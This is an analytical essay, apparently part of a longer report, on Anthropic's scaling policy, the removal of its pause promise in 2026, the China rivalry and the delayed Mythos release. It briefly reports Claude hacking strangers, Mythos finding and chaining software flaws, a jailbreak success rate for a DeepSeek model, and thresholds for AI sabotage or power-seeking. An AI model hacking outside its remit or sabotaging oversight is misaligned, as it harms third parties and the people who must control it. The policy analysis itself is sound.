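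Amodei's September essay gives two reasons to fear a Chinese lead. The first is that Chinese developers would risk losing control of their systems, which American companies are trying to prevent. The second is that if those developers kept control, China could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones.

Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger more than he demonstrates it. A country might lead in chatbots, robots, hacking or factory automation, and its lead might last a month or a decade. A better model does not supply the minerals, factories and trained soldiers that a drone force needs. Bauschard also thinks the essay contradicts itself, because Amodei fears that AI may escape human control but assumes that China's AI will obey the state.

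Hacking is a more convincing example than drones because it needs no factories. The blog Noahpinion argues that a country with a large lead could attack American banks without much fear of retaliation, since its AI would also protect its own systems. Anthropic's Mythos Preview can find software flaws and combine them into attacks. Anthropic says that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Communist Party would have had first access to it. Ding concedes that this argument has some merit, because Chinese rules may require companies to report flaws to the government, but he doubts that AI will help attackers more than defenders.

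Anthropic also warns that AI could let governments automate surveillance and repression that now require many people. It points to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already use facial recognition on a large scale. This is good evidence of how the Chinese government would use better AI at home, but weaker evidence that a Chinese lead would spread such repression abroad. Ding compares that belief to the old hope that the internet would make countries democratic.

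The danger is therefore plausible, especially if China gained a large and lasting lead in hacking. Amodei has not shown that a lead of a few months would be enough to create it, although he opposes any slowdown that would give China even a small lead.

### An argument any developer can use

Developers with weak safeguards can argue, just as careful ones can, that stopping would help Beijing, and Chinese developers can say the same about Washington. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin says one of the biggest misunderstandings about the two countries is the claim that China would not slow down if America did.

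Amodei told ChinaTalk that it was "absolutely correct" to say China would jump ahead if the United States slowed itself down. He proposed chip controls as a solution, since a wide enough lead would remove this excuse for not slowing down. The excuse is still available while the lead is only a few months. Amodei wanted to use some of the lead to slow down, but President Trump treated it as something to keep. The day after Amodei published his September essay, Trump played down calls for the government to slow AI, saying that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins", ABC News reported.

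Competition with China weakens the race to the top in the United States, because lawmakers who fear China will be slower to penalize companies that are less careful than their rivals.

### Does the argument provoke the rivalry it describes?

Amodei wrote in an essay that his proposed measures could slow China enough to widen the American lead "significantly over the next 3-5 years", according to *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (Global Times, 2026), an article in a Chinese state newspaper. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reported that China's commerce ministry called the essay proof that the United States sought "technological hegemony in AI".

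Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that if China's leaders thought American companies were close to human-level AI, they might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before it succeeded. A large American lead, though meant to deter conflict, might therefore provoke it.

Amodei is at most a small cause of this rivalry. The United States imposed sweeping chip controls in October 2022, before Anthropic had released a product. His September essay also did not prevent diplomacy, since later that month the White House and China agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, a step Amodei applauded.

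A hotline requires little of either side, but a joint slowdown would require much more. The American Enterprise Institute's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) says that an American slowdown has to come with matching Chinese restraint. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation would look like if the United States wanted China's help on safety while restricting its access to computing power. Ding adds that the controls could undermine one promising way to verify an agreement, which is to build monitoring into the chips. Anthropic answers that a stronger position gives the United States more to bargain with. That would be more persuasive if Anthropic said which controls it would support relaxing and what it would want in return.

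### What the China measures cost Anthropic

Chinese critics also accuse Anthropic of protecting its business. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Export controls hold back some of these competitors and cost Anthropic little directly, since it buys chips rather than sells them. Anthropic supported stronger controls in 2025, while Microsoft and Nvidia took a different view, according to Semafor's *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance*.

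The ban on Chinese-owned customers is better evidence of sincerity. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times in September 2025 that the ban would cost revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. If that means $200 million to $300 million a year, it was about 4 to 7 percent of Anthropic's 2025 revenue. The ban may also have made it harder for competitors to distill Claude, so the net cost was probably smaller. No other frontier developer had adopted the same ban by December 2025, so it had not yet started a race to the top, even among American companies.

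### Safety commitments in China

Three Chinese developers, Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI, signed the Seoul commitments of 2024, but METR had found no safety frameworks from them by December 2025.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a separate set of commitments organized by a Chinese industry association. They promised to test their models for dangers, set up safety teams and be more open about their work. These promises are closer to the ones American companies made to the White House in 2023 than to Anthropic's if-then commitments.

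The closest Chinese counterpart to Anthropic's policy was a framework published in July 2025 by Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing organization that works on AI safety. It sets "red lines" that a model must not cross and "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings. The basic idea had therefore reached China, though a research institute faces less commercial pressure than DeepSeek or Alibaba.

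Chinese developers are further behind in practice. Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025, and none had published tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers. An American government center found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for American models. Anthropic and the American government have an interest in making Chinese models look bad, but the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index also found Chinese developers well behind the American leaders.

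Little of the progress in China can be traced to Anthropic. The Seoul summit and Chinese organizations prompted the main steps, and the Chinese government may have more influence than any foreign company's example. In 2026 the head of China's Ministry of State Security called for faster work on a system to manage AI security risks. Beijing can impose such a system on every Chinese developer at once, much as Amodei says a single law could bind Western developers.

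## The promise to pause, from 2023 to its removal in 2026

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised not to train or release a model unless its safeguards were adequate to the danger. This promise was the part of the policy most likely to require a sacrifice from the company, so it is the best test of whether the policy restrained Anthropic or mainly gave it permission to continue. People began arguing over that question within weeks of the first version's release.

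### What Anthropic promised in 2023

When Anthropic (2023) announced the policy, it presented the promise as an incentive as well as a limit. To build more capable models, the company would have to solve the safety problems they raised, which it described "as a way to unlock further scaling". In the meantime, it could use its most powerful permitted models to develop safeguards for the next level.

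For the promise to pause to work, Anthropic had to notice the danger before a model reached it. Version 1.0 called for tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute. Anthropic also aimed for a sixfold margin in effective compute between the warning and the danger. Suppose the warning comes at 10 units and the danger begins at 60. If staff test a model at just under 10 units and find nothing, they test it again at just under 40, which leaves them time to stop before 60.

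After a warning, Anthropic could switch on the safeguards for the next level and continue training if they were ready. If they were not, it had to pause training and work out whether the tests had been too cautious. If the model really was close to the next level, training had to stay paused until Anthropic had defined that level and put its security measures in place. If the model had already passed it, staff had to lock down the weights immediately, and executives had to consider deleting them.

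Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, during which customers would keep using the models they already had. Version 3.4 contains no such promise, and Anthropic's computing contracts would now make a long pause much harder to afford.

### The debate of 2023

Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the policy, argued that policies like it were "pauses done right". He thought the campaigners calling for a pause in AI development had no clear proposal. If they had a condition in mind for ending the pause, they could ask companies to write it into a scaling policy. If they wanted development to stop for good, they could ask for a condition that no company could meet.

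He also thought this approach was politically easier. Companies and governments give up possible future gains more willingly than gains they can already see, and the strictest rules would apply only to models that did not yet exist. If most companies accepted the rules voluntarily, governments would have an obvious reason to impose them on the rest.

The later stages of Hubinger's plan depended on new research. Developers could already test whether a model could do something dangerous. If a model was capable of seizing power, they would also have to show that it would not try, and nobody knew how to do that. Hubinger wanted companies to admit this in their policies and commit to stopping if they built such a model before they understood its inner workings well enough.

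One critic objected that tests cover only the dangers people have thought of, so a company could pass them all and still cause a catastrophe. Hubinger replied that this was why he wanted to test how well developers understood their models, since a developer with that understanding would notice a problem nobody had predicted. This answers the objection in principle, but no such test existed. More than two years later, Anthropic wrote in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) that it still could not specify in detail which tests and safeguards future models would need.

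Paul Christiano, whose work with ARC Evals had inspired the policy, supported it with more reservations in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*. He thought even an early policy like Anthropic's reduced risk, because it made protective measures urgent and made a pause more likely if the company could not put them in place quickly. But he did not consider voluntary policies a substitute for regulation. He thought a lasting, enforced global pause would reduce the risk further, but it would be costly and politically difficult, and he did not want it to be the only option.

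Supporters also described scaling policies as a compromise that people with very different views of the danger could accept. Critics answered that the strong objections to the policies had already disproved this. But the objections came mainly from people who wanted stricter measures, and several companies and governments soon took up the idea.

Simeon Campos, posting as simeon_c, criticized the policies more broadly in *Responsible scaling policies are risk management done wrong* (2023). He argued that they left out basic parts of risk management, gave a misleadingly rosy picture of the danger and let companies promise more than they delivered. He expected the policies to do harm by default and wanted companies to start from established risk management instead.

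In many established industries, a company first decides how much risk is acceptable and then shows that it is below that level. Anthropic promised to keep risks "below acceptable levels" but never gave a figure. Campos thought that nobody could rule out a 1 percent chance of human extinction from ASL-3 models, in which case "catastrophic scaling" would be a more accurate name. If companies took a 1 percent risk in ten separate decisions, the total risk would be about 9.6 percent (1 − 0.99¹⁰).

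Defenders replied that companies had left out stricter rules because naming every test, and saying in advance which safeguards would be enough, was an unsolved research problem. This explains why Anthropic could not give a reliable figure for the risk, but it also weakens the case for calling further scaling responsible. Campos accepted that much of the work on scaling policies would be useful within a better framework, so he and the defenders disagreed less about the tests than about what a company could claim after passing them.

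He proposed calling the policies "voluntary safety commitments". Other critics agreed that "responsible scaling" assumed that companies could manage the risks of further scaling, and one described the policies as obvious "safety-washing". Anthropic did assume this, stating in version 1.0 that its goal was to use more dangerous models safely, not to prohibit them.

Critics also worried that a reassuring name would make governments less willing to impose a pause or pass laws. Hubinger and Christiano both wanted laws as well, and Hubinger called the campaign for a pause a push in the right direction. But a critic could accept that they were sincere and still think officials would take the word "responsible" to mean that companies had the problem under control, and so want companies to tell officials plainly that their policies were not enough.

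### How the exceptions grew

Anthropic never promised to pause in all circumstances. Version 1.0 allowed it to loosen its rules in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state's reckless scaling being about to cause a global catastrophe. A week later, ARC Evals suggested a wider exception in its own proposal. A company could continue scaling if other developers' scaling was unacceptably dangerous and it had tried everything else, including an intensive campaign for regulation, but it would have to tell its employees, its board and governments that its own scaling was no longer safe.

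According to GovAI, Anthropic broadened its exception in the second version of the policy, which took effect in October 2024. OpenAI added a similar clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025.

| | Anthropic, 2023 | Anthropic, 2024 | OpenAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What another developer must do | Scale so recklessly that global catastrophe is imminent | Pass a capability threshold, or be about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so pose a serious risk to the world | Release a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
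| Why loosening might be justified | AI would help defend against the danger | Anthropic would add little to the existing risk | The overall risk has changed |
| Duties of the company | Consult governments and explain the case publicly where possible | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government for regulation | Confirm the change in risk, announce the adjustment and stay more protective than the other developer |

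While the 2023 exception was for something like a war, the 2024 version could apply to ordinary competition, since any leading company might fall behind on safeguards. It also reversed the reasoning of version 1.0, where Anthropic wrote that other companies' dangerous models would not make its own acceptable.

The weakness of the newer argument is that every company can use it. Suppose five companies could each add one percentage point to the risk of catastrophe by dropping their safeguards. Each can argue that the other four might add four points whatever it does, so its own contribution is small by comparison. If all five act on this, the total risk rises by five points. Anthropic's duty to campaign for regulation was meant to prevent this, but the campaign could fail. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer would slow the decline in safeguards but still allow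 it.

Google DeepMind also wrote, in 2025, that its adoption of its own safety protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

Other changes made a pause less likely even without the exception. Version 1.0 had promised to define ASL-4 before Anthropic trained any model that needed ASL-3. Anthropic dropped this promise in March 2025, two months before it activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4, explaining that dangerous capabilities did not fall naturally into separate levels. It had already given up the sixfold safety margin in 2024. In its review of the policy's first year, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed the tests in one area to establish the margin, because its methods could not predict capabilities that precisely.

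By version 2.2, Anthropic could also avoid a pause by using temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance as the full ASL-3 standard. For example, it could use a weaker model to answer questions on dangerous topics or keep the weights on an isolated network. If these measures failed, it promised to withdraw the model or delete its weights, but it expected to have to do this only rarely. Together, these changes made the promise considerably easier to keep in 2025 than in 2023. Most of them were reasonable on their own, since a company should not halt its work because of a badly designed test.

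### What version 3.0 changed

In February 2026, Anthropic removed the general promise to pause and divided its safety measures into those it would carry out alone and those it recommended for the whole industry. The table shows this division as of version 3.4.

| Capability threshold | What Anthropic plans to do by itself | What it recommends for every frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Help for novices with known chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
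| Help for well-funded teams with new weapons | Extend protections of similar strength to more kinds of request, and advise governments on defenses | Make the same argument for well-funded attackers, probably with security close to RAND's Security Level 4 |
| AI capable of sabotage with lasting consequences | Report on its models' abilities, its monitoring and the overall risk | Make a strong argument that AI will not carry out such sabotage |
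| Automated research | Fund and complete ambitious security projects, keep records of all critical AI development and test its models' behavior | Make a strong argument covering state-backed users, thieves, employees up to the chief executive, and the AI itself |

Security Level 4, from RAND's scale for protecting model weights, is roughly what a company would need to resist theft by a state. The change affected future safeguards, and GovAI points out that Anthropic did not weaken any already in use. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strict requirements and could lower them if rivals were careless. Now it starts from weaker requirements and promises to go further only if rivals do so too or if it has a clear lead.

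Anthropic added two kinds of public document to keep pressure on itself. One, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists safety goals that the company promises to try not to lower merely because it cannot meet them. By April 2026, Anthropic had reported meeting two of these goals, which were to launch a set of ambitious security research projects and to finish an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. It met both within six weeks, but starting research is much easier than producing security that works. Anthropic then replaced the first goal with more detailed ones for the projects themselves.

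The other new document, the Risk Report, covers the models Anthropic has released and some that it uses only internally. In it, Anthropic must say how dangerous its models are after safeguards and whether their benefits justify that danger. Anthropic also promises to say when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model's contribution looks small compared with that of rivals' models. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to go ahead. If a comparison with rivals plays a major part in that decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report.

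This brings the policy closer to what Campos asked for, because Anthropic now assesses the overall risk instead of only checking whether a model has crossed a threshold. But Anthropic has still not stated how much risk would be too much, so it can publish a Risk Report showing a high risk and then proceed.

### The arguments for dropping the promise

Anthropic gave the collective action problem as its main reason, since a lone pause would let less careful developers set the pace.

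Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, went further, arguing that some companies close to the frontier would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity to overtake it, not as a warning. He did not think the AI industry fit the prisoner's dilemma in the earlier example, where companies A and B both do better if both are careful, and a careful first move by one might encourage the other.

Karnofsky also doubted that a pause would alarm governments into acting. He thought Anthropic was likely to spend a long time unable to show that its models were safe or convince others that they were dangerous. If it paused then, it might look deluded and help its rivals raise money and recruit staff. Governments might also take a proposal for a general slowdown more seriously from a company that was winning. He accepted that Anthropic might one day be right to pause alone, but he did not think anyone could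 define the right circumstances in advance.

GovAI saw more value in the signal a pause would send. A company that gave up revenue from a new model would show that it took the danger seriously, which might persuade others to act. GovAI did not expect the same effect from a Risk Report that found a high risk but still justified a release. Neither side had direct evidence, because no leading developer had tried a long pause alone. A pause would probably have been most persuasive if Anthropic could have shown outsiders a specific danger they could verify.

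Karnofsky's other main argument was that the promise distorted Anthropic's judgment. The old policy called for protection against state attackers once models could greatly help a state weapons program or dramatically speed up AI research. Anthropic's leaders thought models had a reasonable chance of reaching those thresholds within two years. Karnofsky believed the company could not build that protection in time without pausing, possibly for years, or slowing down almost as much.

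Staff therefore had a strong incentive to conclude that a model was below the threshold or that its safeguards were sufficient. Karnofsky wrote that he had felt this pressure, though he did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable decisions because of it. The distant requirements also made planning harder. Teams could gamble on unlikely breakthroughs or make small improvements and hope that the threshold was far away. He thought teams would accomplish more with a difficult but achievable goal, much as a runner does better aiming for a personal record than a world record.

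An episode from earlier that month partly supports him. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, the lower of its two thresholds for AI research. But Anthropic admitted that this ability was becoming harder to rule out and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, it replaced the policy that contained the threshold.

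Crossing that threshold would not necessarily have forced a pause, though the timing looks bad. Version 2.2 required ASL-3 security, which Anthropic had already activated, and a written case explaining how it had reduced the risk of models pursuing harmful goals. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 the same day as its conclusion. Karnofsky said he had been pushing for the rewrite since February 2025, so a single model's test results probably did not cause it.

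The argument about distorted incentives is a good reason to change who makes the judgment, but a weaker reason to remove the consequences. Anthropic could have let an independent body decide whether a model had crossed a threshold. Karnofsky thought few organizations had the expertise to do this without a conflict of interest, and regarded outside review as an experiment. But an independent decision would not have addressed his larger objection, that the required pause would be a mistake.

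### How people reacted

Many people had taken the promise more literally than Karnofsky did. One critic wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, like Ulysses resisting the Sirens. Karnofsky agreed that people could easily have got that impression and that Anthropic was responsible for it. But he said he had always regarded the first policy as a draft, and that fear of breaking a promise should not stop a company from correcting a mistake.

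The text supports parts of both accounts. Version 1.0 said that Anthropic could change the policy with its board's approval, and that it expected most changes to be "incremental", such as adding a new safety level. A reader in 2023 could tell that the details would change, but had little reason to expect Anthropic to remove the central promise. Versions 2.0 and 2.2 opened by calling the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

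Hubinger argued that the original policy clearly stated when Anthropic would pause. The critic answered that a company has not really committed to anything if it can change the commitment at any time. That goes a little too far, because a public promise still makes a change slow and embarrassing. Karnofsky cited the year of work needed for version 3.0 as evidence that Anthropic could not revise the policy at will. Yet the promise failed in the way its critics had feared, since the company gave it up before keeping it required a large sacrifice.

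GovAI first viewed the rewrite negatively, then became more favorable. Its researchers worried that Anthropic was now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, but they had already doubted that it would ever pause. They thought that if Anthropic had kept the promise, it would have either paused and fallen behind or used the exception, which would have given it a reason to understate how much risk it was adding. They preferred that Anthropic drop the promise openly and publish more about its risks.

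GovAI also thought Anthropic could have promised more, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or board approval for any model above a certain level of capability. The researchers wrote that if only collective action could solve the problem, Anthropic should have been campaigning harder for regulation. Other critics made the same complaint more angrily, arguing that Anthropic treated a lack of political support as fixed when its own leaders could help change it. Amodei's call for an industry-wide slowdown seven months later partly addressed this criticism.

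### The three scenarios in Appendix A

Anthropic retained a few promises that depend on its competitors and put them in an appendix to the policy. The first two concern "highly capable" models, which in version 3.4 means models that cross the threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic must have evidence of | What it must then do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | It has a highly capable model, or is about to, and no competitor will have one soon | Delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
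| Competitors have strong safeguards | Every competitor that has a highly capable model, or soon will, can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed their overall protection, and delay as needed until it does |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | The safeguard is a significant improvement that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

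In the first situation, Anthropic's lead limits how long it has to wait. Suppose Anthropic is nine months ahead and needs a year to make its model safe. It must delay at first, but after six months its competitors' progress may have cut its lead to three months. If Anthropic no longer considers that lead significant, it may go ahead with the safety work unfinished. The policy does not define how large a lead must be to count as significant.

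The second promise applies only if all the relevant competitors are careful, so a single careless one releases Anthropic from it. Suppose five companies are close to building such a model, and each has an independent 80 percent chance of being able to show its model is safe. The chance that all five can do so is about 33 percent (0.8⁵). Anthropic would also need strong evidence about each of them, although companies keep much of their safety work secret.

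Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Critics worry most about this situation because everyone has a reason to hurry. Anthropic thinks a lone pause would do the least good there. If Anthropic justifies going ahead in such a race, despite a high risk across the industry, by comparing itself with rivals, the policy requires it to describe the rivals' safeguards, the benefits of continuing and its own efforts to bring about regulation. Anthropic also says it would strongly consider pausing in cases the appendix does not cover.

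Karnofsky described these promises mainly as a statement of Anthropic's intentions, and thought a real solution to the coordination problem would need a different mechanism. He was also wary of stricter wording, because it might force Anthropic into a damaging delay that nobody believed was useful.

The appendix became more relevant in November 2026, when Anthropic declared the research threshold met, although it judged that its newest model had not crossed it. Even if the next model crossed it, the first promise would probably not apply, because OpenAI and Google were close behind. The second would probably not apply either, because no company's assessment of its own risks earned better than a C+ in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index. The delay Anthropic announced that month therefore seems to have been a choice rather than a requirement of the appendix.

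### What happened to the predictions

By mid-2026, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped their promises to pause, as GovAI had feared. But OpenAI and Google DeepMind had added their competitor clauses before Anthropic rewrote its policy.

Anthropic's 2024 exception came before both. Rivals may have copied it, in which case Anthropic's influence on this point was lowering standards well before 2026. But ARC Evals had recommended an exception to every developer in 2023, and any company that feared losing ground had an obvious reason to write one.

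xAI's retreat is also poor evidence that rivals were following Anthropic down, because it removed its thresholds for hacking ability six months before the rewrite.

GovAI hoped that rivals would publish their own Risk Reports and roadmaps. When it wrote, no other frontier developer explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. Rivals' closest equivalents exist mainly because of the law. GovAI found that the reports California and the European Union's code of practice call for cover broadly similar information to Anthropic's Risk Reports. But the Californian reports go to a state agency, so they do little to help the public compare companies. Rivals would also have to write them regardless of what Anthropic published.

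The race to the top has therefore worked poorly for the promise to pause. Rivals published frameworks and built classifiers, which let them keep selling their models. They had less reason to copy a promise that might stop those sales, and Anthropic itself decided the promise was a mistake.

Campos's warning about companies promising more than they delivered has held up well for the pause, but less well for the rest of the policy. Anthropic did build the ASL-3 safeguards it had promised, and Karnofsky believes it would not have made its models so resistant to misuse without something like the policy. Christiano was right that the policy would make such measures urgent, but his expectation that it would also make a pause more likely remains unproven. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, then voluntarily delayed its models in November. Years of planning for a pause may have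 made that decision easier, but the dangers Anthropic could see by then may have done so too.

Hubinger's plan worked up to the point where it was supposed to become binding. Companies wrote policies and some governments turned parts of them into law, but no American law requires a developer to prove a more powerful model is safe before building it. In 2026 Hubinger wrote that people should give less weight to his original argument, because he considered binding rules of that kind extremely unlikely. He saw version 3.0 as an attempt to reduce risk through openness instead. Another participant in the 2023 debate, who had disagreed with the skeptics of scaling policies, wrote that the skeptics' view had held up better.

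Critics also think the policies made them miss a better opportunity. One estimated that about 60 percent of the AI safety field's talent and money had gone into tests and conditional promises, when it could have gone into persuading governments to limit the computing power used for training. Others in the field thought this overstated the shift. Karnofsky replied that he had seen even less political support for an immediate slowdown than for conditional rules. He was probably right about those years, but that does not show how much support critics could have built if more of the field had backed them.

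The events of November 2026 give some support to Karnofsky's argument about incentives. Version 2.2 had a similar threshold for a dramatic acceleration in AI research. Once it was reached, the policy required at least ASL-4 security, strong enough to stop a state from stealing the weights. In version 3.4, security of about that strength is only a recommendation for the industry. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to meet that standard, stop training, use its exception or find a reason to say the threshold was still some way off. Anthropic declared the threshold in the new policy met before any single model had clearly crossed it.

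A company can more easily admit that its work has become dangerous if it faces no automatic penalty. Critics see the lack of a penalty as the new policy's flaw, because the declaration did not oblige Anthropic to stop anything.

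## The delayed release of Mythos and the need to be at the frontier

Before the delay it announced in November 2026, Anthropic had also held back its first Claude model in 2022 and its Mythos models in early 2026. The Responsible Scaling Policy required neither of those earlier delays. The policy did not exist in 2022, and it had no capability threshold for hacking, the main worry about Mythos.

Over those four years Anthropic changed its mind about how close to the frontier it should be. In 2022 Amodei wanted to stay reasonably close to the best models, but by October 2026 he was arguing that Anthropic's influence on other companies depended heavily on being at the frontier. If he is right, building the best models and selling them widely is part of the safety strategy. But if a company just behind the leaders has nearly as much influence, Anthropic has been speeding up AI for little extra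 safety.

### The promise that investors heard

Anthropic trained the first Claude in spring 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and used it only for research until the public models had nearly caught up. In its 2023 essay on its core views, Anthropic wrote that it generally did not publish its work on making models more capable, because it did not want to speed up the field. It also tried to be careful about demonstrating what its models could do.

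Anthropic probably lost an early lead with consumers because of the delay, which did not stop OpenAI from starting a boom. Few outsiders knew what Anthropic was holding back, so the delay could hardly set an example at the time. It did affect OpenAI's reputation later. In 2023 Helen Toner, then on OpenAI's board, co-wrote a paper that contrasted Anthropic's restraint with OpenAI's conduct. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was angry about the paper, and his anger contributed to his attempt to remove her. He evidently cared about the comparison, but he responded by objecting to it rather than by delaying a model.

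Some people believed that Anthropic had promised never to push the frontier. Dustin Moskovitz, a founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, got the impression from talking to Amodei that the company had committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, who spoke to Amodei in October 2022, understood him to mean that Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for research, but would sell only second-best ones and wait for someone else to release a better model first. Nishad Singh, an executive at FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that was also an early investor, reportedly had the same impression.

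Anthropic never published such a promise. Amodei's remark in the 2022 podcast about not racing ahead described only an intention. The Responsible Scaling Policy made further scaling depend on Anthropic's safeguards, not on what rivals had already released. Some employees later said that restraint had been a priority in the early years but never an explicit policy.

In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 and announced that it "sets new industry benchmarks". It said that Opus, the largest version, beat its peers on most of the common tests. Critics replied that Anthropic was either pushing the frontier or exaggerating. The charge of exaggeration had some basis, since a recent version of OpenAI's GPT-4 scored higher than Opus on every test where both had published results. Opus may still have been better at graduate-level science questions. Defenders thought that releasing a slightly better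 model a year after GPT-4 would hardly accelerate the race.

When asked directly about its current policy, Anthropic said that it had no rule against releasing models well beyond the state of the art, and that it believed Claude 3 had been noticeably beyond it.

Moskovitz and Gwern formed the same impression separately, so Amodei probably did describe a plan of this kind. He may not have meant it as a promise, but people gave Anthropic money, advice and goodwill partly because they took it as one, and the company did not announce that its plan had changed. Because Anthropic had never published the plan, outsiders could only argue about what Amodei had said in private.

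### Holding back Mythos

By 2026 Anthropic was clearly pushing the frontier. It had its first Mythos-class models in February. In April it announced Mythos Preview, which it considered too dangerous for public release because of its skill at hacking, and gave access only to a small group of partners working on cyber defense. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic made a Mythos-class model generally available in June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking.

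A model that finds software flaws helps both attackers and defenders, but defenders need more time because a flaw remains dangerous until the software's maker has written a fix and users have installed it. Anthropic's partners could start looking for flaws before any attacker had a comparable tool. Anthropic said in October that China's GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting flaws, so the partners' head start over users of that model was at most about eight months. The safety benefit depends on how many serious flaws the partners fixed in that time. Organizations outside the group benefited only if they used software that the partners had helped to repair.

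Amodei estimated that Anthropic had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The loss was probably real, though smaller than four months. He counted from when Anthropic first had the models, and it would have spent some of that time on ordinary testing anyway. Anthropic could also use Mythos in its own research during the delay, so it gave up more of its commercial lead than its research lead.

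Anthropic kept quiet about the first Claude when it delayed that release, but in April 2026 it publicly described what Mythos could do while holding it back. Defenders needed the warning. But rivals also learned from the announcement that such a model was possible and that Anthropic had one, so a company can speed up the race even while holding back a product.

*Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, published in Ben Thompson's newsletter Stratechery, expressed sympathy for people who dismiss Anthropic's warnings as marketing. It pointed out that Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards, only two months after calling Mythos Preview too dangerous for the public. The warning did advertise the model's power. But withholding Mythos Preview was consistent with releasing Fable 5 if the new safeguards worked, and a company interested only in publicity could have given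 the same warning and sold the model immediately.

The delay did not satisfy the American government. *Anthropic's AI safety paradox* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House shut down Anthropic's flagship models within days of the June release. Fable 5 was in use again by August. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the government needs the power to block a model first and argue later, but that it used this power in a "terrible ad hoc fashion" that damaged relations with allies. A rival could have concluded that the government gives a company little credit for months of caution.

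There is no clear sign that the Mythos delay changed how rivals release their models. Limited early access was already common, and OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages in 2019 because it feared misuse. Evidence of Anthropic's influence would have to be more specific, such as a rival declaring a model too dangerous to sell, giving it to defenders first and naming the safeguard it was waiting for. In October Amodei cited the delay as a sacrifice by Anthropic, not as a practice others had adopted.

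### Nine criticisms and nine sacrifices

Amodei made that argument in a public exchange with Nathan Calvin, the chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI. The exchange began with the leak of a draft federal AI safety law that Anthropic had given to a few congressional offices. Critics objected that the draft would override much of the states' authority. Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal lobbying, replied that the company wanted only narrow limits on state law and would revise the draft. On October 19, 2026, Calvin wrote that Cimino had not addressed the central issue of what kind of company Anthropic had become. He listed nine reasons for concern, and Amodei replied two days later.

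Mowshowitz reproduced Calvin's list and summarized Amodei's answers.

| Calvin's criticism | Amodei's answer |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a team designing its own chips | Ordinary business that predates his call for a slower pace |
| It has made deals for $500 billion of computing power | The same |
| Claude now "leads" 26 percent of its AI development tasks | The same |
| It spends huge amounts of computing power on speeding up AI research | The same |
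| It dropped its promise to pause alone | The company needed flexibility |
| It wrote a weaker compliance framework, with nothing binding on the internal use of models | The company needed flexibility |
| It told Congress that Claude's hacking of strangers was "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" | Anthropic could have handled this better |
| It commented that "you can't do safety from second place" | Anthropic could have handled this better |
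| It circulated the draft bill | Anthropic could have handled this better |

Amodei took responsibility for the last three. In Mowshowitz's reading, Amodei did not think they showed that anything was badly wrong, since a company that never makes a mistake is probably being too cautious. Anthropic had already withdrawn its statement to Congress about the hacking.

"Ordinary business" reasonably describes the chip team and the computing deals, but it fits automated research poorly, because Anthropic's own policy treats AI that speeds up AI research as one of four dangers serious enough to need a threshold. Rivals automate their research too, but that is the race to the bottom that Anthropic set out to counteract.

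Amodei then listed nine decisions from the past year that he said had hurt Anthropic commercially and made AI safer. He thought they far outweighed Calvin's list. The table shows each decision's likely cost and what is known about its effect on competitors.

| Decision | Likely cost to Anthropic | Effect on rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting California's SB 53 and other state laws | Political risk at a time when regulation was unpopular | The laws bind other large developers |
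| Strict biology filters | Some customers | Rivals have filters too, but some sell against Anthropic's strictness |
| Delaying Mythos | Part of its lead | None that is clear |
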